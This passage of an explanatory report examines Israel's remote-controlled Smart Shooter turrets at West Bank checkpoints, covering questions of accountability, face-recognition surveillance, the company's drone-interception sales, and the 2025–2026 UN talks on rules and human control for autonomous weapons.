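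In 2020, the UN human-rights office (OHCHR) published guidance on accountability for the use of less-lethal weapons. The advance text, *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019), covers soldiers doing police work, including outside their own country. It is not a treaty, but it draws on human-rights law that binds states. Force must be strictly necessary, and officers must try to calm a situation before they use it. They must also minimize the effect on bystanders, which is hard to do with gas in a crowded camp. Every injury from a less-lethal weapon should go to an independent authority for investigation, even if the shot appears to have been lawful.

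The guidance also recommends that officers wear name tags or numbers. A person hit by the turret cannot see the operator. Unless the army keeps a log and opens it to investigators, that person would find it harder to bring a complaint than someone shot by a soldier in the street. Amro told the Associated Press that people feared misuse without accountability.

His concern has precedent. OCHA reports in *Excessive use of force and lack of accountability* that possible excessive force in the West Bank has rarely led to effective investigations. Michaeli likewise found that the military seldom investigated breaches of its rules and closed most of the cases it did open. The army rejected her conclusions, saying that its legal corps examines allegations thoroughly and that some complainants refuse to testify. Turret video could help settle such disputes only if investigators can get it.

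The published accounts of the turrets do not name anyone injured by one and mention no formal complaint or official inquiry. The OECD incident entry on the Hebron gun records concern about possible harm but no actual injury. This is only weak evidence that the turrets are safe, because almost all the reporting dates from autumn 2022 and someone hit during a clash may not know whether a turret or a soldier fired the round.

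There is no public record of a malfunction or a hack. "Any failure of this technology could impact many people," Amro said in the Haaretz article that AURDIP reposted, and hundreds of people pass the gun every day. The likelihood of a failure is unknown because neither Smart Shooter nor the army has published reliability tests for the turrets. A cable link would be harder to hack than a wireless one, but the army has not said which it chose.

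### Were Palestinians test subjects for exports?

"Israeli security companies use Palestinians as training objects," Amro told MintPress, in the article that ZNetwork reprinted. He said the army tries out new technology on Palestinians and the companies then sell it abroad. It is undisputed that the army called the Hebron system a pilot and tested it on Palestinians who had no say. The claim about exports needs separate evidence.

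Smart Shooter did not need Hebron to find foreign customers. The same MintPress article reports that by autumn 2022 the company already had contracts with the US Department of Defense and the Dutch and German armies. Its business has grown since. Globes' *Smart Shooter raises NIS 200m in TASE IPO* reports that it raised 200 million shekels on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange in March 2026, in an offering that valued the company at 640 million shekels before the new money. Europe accounted for 40% of its revenue and Israel for 36%.

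The larger orders since then are mostly for shooting down drones. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported the May order for Hoppers, and EDR Magazine's *Smart Shooter to supply additional SMASH Hopper systems* (2026) carries the company's announcement of another in June. Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) covers the September agreement.

| 2026 | Buyer | Product | Value | Stated use |
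|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Israeli Defence Ministry | SMASH Hopper | NIS 6.7 million, up to 14.6 million with options | Drones on the northern border |
| May | US Army | SMASH rifle sights | $10.7 million | Not given |
| June | Israeli Defence Ministry | SMASH Hopper | NIS 5.8 million, up to 7.4 million with options | "A range of battlefield threats" |
| September | US counter-drone task force | SMASH rifle sights, training and services | Up to $150 million over three years, with no commitment to buy that amount | Drones |

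The American agreement raised Smart Shooter's share price by 31% in a day, even though the company had lost $4.9 million in the first half of the year. The agreement is poor evidence for Amro's charge. A sight that helps a soldier hit a small drone with a rifle bullet uses the same basic tracking method as the Hebron turret, but an American buyer would learn very little about drones from a trial with sponge rounds at a checkpoint.

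The Hopper orders are more relevant, because the Hopper is the product that Smart Shooter identified in the West Bank. But the buyer was Israel, so they are not exports. The May order was a response to Hezbollah's drones, which killed an Israeli officer in southern Lebanon that month. The June announcement is more suggestive, because in it the company calls the SMASH family "combat-proven", says that the Israeli army has used Hoppers for several years, and recommends them for "dense urban terrain" and the protection of sensitive facilities. The West Bank turrets may be part of that record, but the company does not mention Hebron or al-Aroub, and it could base the "combat-proven" claim on Israel's recent wars alone.

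The sales show that Smart Shooter profits from a reputation built partly on the Israeli army's use of its products, but not that the Hebron pilot won it any customers. A foreign order for a Hopper that fires sponge rounds or tear gas, or a sales presentation that cited the checkpoint, would be much better evidence of that, though neither has come to light. The company has an interest in the market for less-lethal weapons, since it holds a US patent on aiming them. Amro's objection to the trial does not depend on whether it led to foreign sales, because the people who had to walk under the gun to reach work or school bore the risk of the experiment either way.

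## What does the case show about rules for autonomous weapons?

Smart Shooter's turrets became part of the debate about autonomous weapons within two months, although a soldier chooses each target. The Associated Press report of November 2022 included both residents' complaints and Paul Scharre's worry about the lack of international norms for "killer robots". In June 2023 Human Rights Watch cited the turrets when it argued for a new treaty. It correctly called them "remote-controlled gun turrets" and listed them with drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack.

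Human Rights Watch based its argument on what it saw as a trend towards digital dehumanisation. Israel already used face recognition to watch Palestinians, and its soldiers already fired some weapons by remote control. A senior Israeli defence official had recently said that the authorities were looking at the ability of combat systems "to operate independently". Human Rights Watch feared that autonomous weapons would help automate uses of force that it considers frequently unlawful.

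The fear that remote-controlled guns will lead to autonomous ones is reasonable, because a gun that already tracks a person and times the shot needs little new hardware to choose the person. But buying a remote-controlled gun does not mean an army has decided to buy an autonomous one, and there is no public evidence that the Israeli army has removed soldiers from control of these turrets.

Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of about 270 organisations that wants a treaty to halt this trend. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, sets out what the treaty should contain. It would require states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would ban weapons that inherently operate without such control and autonomous weapons that target people, for example by detecting their weight, heat or sound.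 Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under rules that keep a person in control. At least 129 countries support negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Face recognition at the same checkpoint

The best evidence for the surveillance part of the argument comes from Checkpoint 56. In Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid*, witnesses say they first encountered a face-recognition system called Red Wolf there in 2022, the year the army mounted the gun. Red Wolf relies on databases that contain only Palestinians' data, and soldiers use it to decide who may pass. It also records people who never agreed to register.

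Since 2020, soldiers in Hebron have used a phone app called Blue Wolf to collect pictures of faces. The app ranks military units by how many pictures they take. It retrieves records from Wolf Pack, a database that holds Palestinians' addresses, their family members and whether the authorities want them for questioning. Amnesty International UK says there is strong evidence that Red Wolf is linked to both Blue Wolf and Wolf Pack. An activist from the Hebron neighbourhood of Tel Rumeida told Amnesty that soldiers scan a face "and suddenly their behaviour towards us changes".

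There is no public evidence that any of these systems is connected to the turrets. Amnesty's researchers visited Hebron before the gun arrived. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, says it "would be a short step" for police to feed biometric data into an autonomous weapon, and cites *Automated Apartheid* for an example of the databases that already exist. The submission reports no link to the Hebron gun, though it would have been an obvious place to do so if Amnesty had known of one.

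The two systems could still work together without a direct connection, since a soldier at the turnstile could radio a description to the gun's operator. Nobody has reported this either. A direct connection would matter more, because the software could then highlight people from a database and the operator might only approve its suggestions. Human Rights Watch warns that operators who do not understand how a system picks targets may be unable to catch its mistakes.

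### Would a treaty cover the gun?

An opponent of the campaigners can reply that the turret is not the kind of weapon they want to ban. The main draft rules come from a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons in war. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from that December, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Amnesty's definition depends on whether the weapon applies force because of its sensors or because of "an immediate human command". If Michal Mor's description of the turret is right, it falls outside both definitions.

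The turret falls outside the draft's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon because a soldier marks a particular person and then pulls the trigger. Its crowd-control munitions do not exempt it. Under the draft, a weapon can meet the definition even if an army uses it only to injure people, and even if a person has set the parameters of the target. An army could not avoid the definition by loading sponge rounds and setting a gun to fire at anyone who climbs a fence.

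In addition to its bans, Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty would require meaningful human control over the use of force with any weapon, so it would cover the soldier who operates the turret. That soldier would have to understand how the system works and be able to intervene, and the system would have to be predictable. The treaty would also limit where, for how long and against what targets the system could operate.

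The turret meets some of these demands easily, since it stands in one place and the soldier decides whom to mark. It is less clear that the soldier can intervene, because neither Smart Shooter nor the army has said whether releasing the trigger cancels a shot the software is still holding back. The soldier would also need to know what the software does not do. For example, the published descriptions of SMASH mention no check for bystanders.

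Tear gas is harder to reconcile with meaningful control. Human Rights Watch quotes Article 36, a British campaign group, which says a person must control a weapon's effects, among other things. A soldier can choose where a canister lands but not which bedrooms the gas enters. A strict reading of this requirement could therefore restrict the use of tear gas over al-Aroub but still allow the gun on its tower.

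However, a soldier who fully understands the turret and can cancel any shot can still choose to fire at a child. The police who injured people with sponge rounds in East Jerusalem aimed and fired by hand. A treaty on autonomy would not address decisions like these, for which the rules on when soldiers may shoot at civilians matter more.

### The gap between war and policing

The rules on using force depend on whether a soldier is fighting or policing. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters and accepts some harm to civilians, if it is not excessive compared with the military gain. Human-rights law is much stricter about policing, allowing force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Dispersing a crowd of stone-throwers is normally policing, even when soldiers do it.

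Humanitarian law governs occupation, but human-rights law is also involved because an occupying army must keep order among civilians. In 2022, during talks on explosive weapons, Israel said that the law of armed conflict and human-rights law "remain distinct and apply in different circumstances". The International Court of Justice, however, had found in its 2004 opinion on the separation wall that human-rights treaties also bind Israel in the occupied territories. The army and a human-rights lawyer could therefore judge the same sponge round by different rules.

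The CCW drafts offer little help, because the convention is about armed conflict. The December 2025 text has no provision on law enforcement. It calls for human judgement and control to ensure that weapons comply with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed similar wording in a later draft because it left room for human-rights law.

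That opening seems to have narrowed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists several later drafts and a final report, which the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report at a meeting and said the purpose of human control was to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human-rights law can also apply during armed conflict, so the phrase need not exclude it, but it doesn't help someone arguing about a police operation. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

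A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would close much of the gap. Police use weapons almost exclusively against people, so Amnesty reasons that such a ban would keep all autonomous weapons, including less-lethal ones, out of policing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC warned that armies and police might otherwise use these weapons for law enforcement, probably in breach of human-rights law. The ban would not apply to the Hebron turret while a soldier picks the target, but it would stop the army from replacing that soldier with software.

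### Israel's position and the Geneva decision

Israel told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons in armed conflicts. It argued that such weapons could serve humanitarian as well as military purposes. It also wanted the talks to stay within the CCW and remain about "lethal" autonomous weapons. The word "lethal" could matter for a future gun that fires only sponge rounds, although the December 2025 draft makes it harder to argue that a weapon falls outside the rules because it only injures people.

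Israel also wrote that no rule of international law refers to "human control" over weapons, and that control is "not an end in and of itself". Five years earlier, Israel (2019) had assured the CCW talks that human judgment would "always be an integral part" of any process involving autonomous weapons. The two statements are compatible because a government can promise to keep people involved while denying that the law requires it. But they make Mor's "man in the loop" a weaker safeguard than it sounds. On Israel's view, the army and the manufacturer chose to put a soldier at the turret's controls, and no treaty specifically obliges them to keep one there.

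In November 2026 the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' report. An Irish-led group of 50 states wanted to spend 25 days in 2027 negotiating a binding protocol. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those resisting a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

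The conference ran over into Saturday, 21 November, and ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning, both terms had been removed from the text, which now referred only to "an instrument", with no settled legal status. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the AP also reported that states had made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

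The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a binding text in 2028. Human Rights Watch prefers a forum that votes, and Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now go elsewhere. A separate treaty could also cover policing, which would make it much more relevant to Hebron. But it would not bind states that stayed out, and Israel has already objected to initiatives outside the CCW, saying they risk fragmenting the work.

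### Scharre's warning and the guns called Roeh-Yoreh

In the 2022 Associated Press report, Scharre warned that without international norms it was only a matter of time before automated systems like the turrets used deadly force. The Israeli army had already used deadly force with remote-controlled guns. It had deployed a system called Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-fires", along the Gaza fence since 2008 and used it against Palestinians who approached. Each system combines surveillance equipment on a tower with a gun that fires live ammunition by remote control. Roeh-Yoreh is made by Rafael, a large Israeli arms company with no reported part in the Hebron turrets.

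On 7 October 2023 the towers failed at the job the army had built them for. Hamas easily disabled them with drones early in its attack, and its fighters crossed into Israel, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. A gun that depends on exposed cameras and a remote operator is vulnerable to an enemy who can destroy the equipment. That weakness matters less against unarmed people at a checkpoint, so the army still had reasons to use such guns in the West Bank.

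Fourteen months later, Israeli Army Radio reported that the army would place dozens of Roeh-Yoreh systems there, at settlement entrances and other key points. Production had begun, and the stated aim was to prevent armed attacks and infiltration into settlements. WAFA's *Israel plans to deploy automated weapon systems in the West Bank* (2024), from the official Palestinian news agency, describes the aim as restricting Palestinians' movement and adds that a reconnaissance unit, Unit 636, would operate the guns from command centres. These accounts all rely on the same radio report of a plan, and they do not establish that the army put up any of the towers.

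Palestinian critics raised objections much like those in Hebron. Bashar Qaryouti, an anti-settlement activist, warned in The New Arab's *Israel expands use of dystopian technology in the West Bank* (2024) that the system might misidentify someone. Such a mistake is far more likely to be fatal with live ammunition than with sponge rounds. Suleiman Bisharat, an analyst of Israeli affairs, argued that Israel wants such technology partly to shield its soldiers from prosecution. A soldier who fires remotely is still legally responsible for the shot, but an unseen operator is harder to prosecute.

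Judging by the army's plans, Scharre was right that remote guns in the West Bank might turn deadly. The plans give weaker support to the view that a lack of norms on "killer robots" was the cause. Operators fire Roeh-Yoreh by remote control, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped the army from using it in Gaza or ordering it for the West Bank. The system also fits poorly with the idea that remote guns soon become autonomous, because the reports still described people firing it from command centres sixteen years after its introduction.

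There is no public report of the turrets in Hebron or al-Aroub firing live rounds. The army could probably switch to live rounds without new technology, since Smart Shooter designed the Hopper to hold a rifle.
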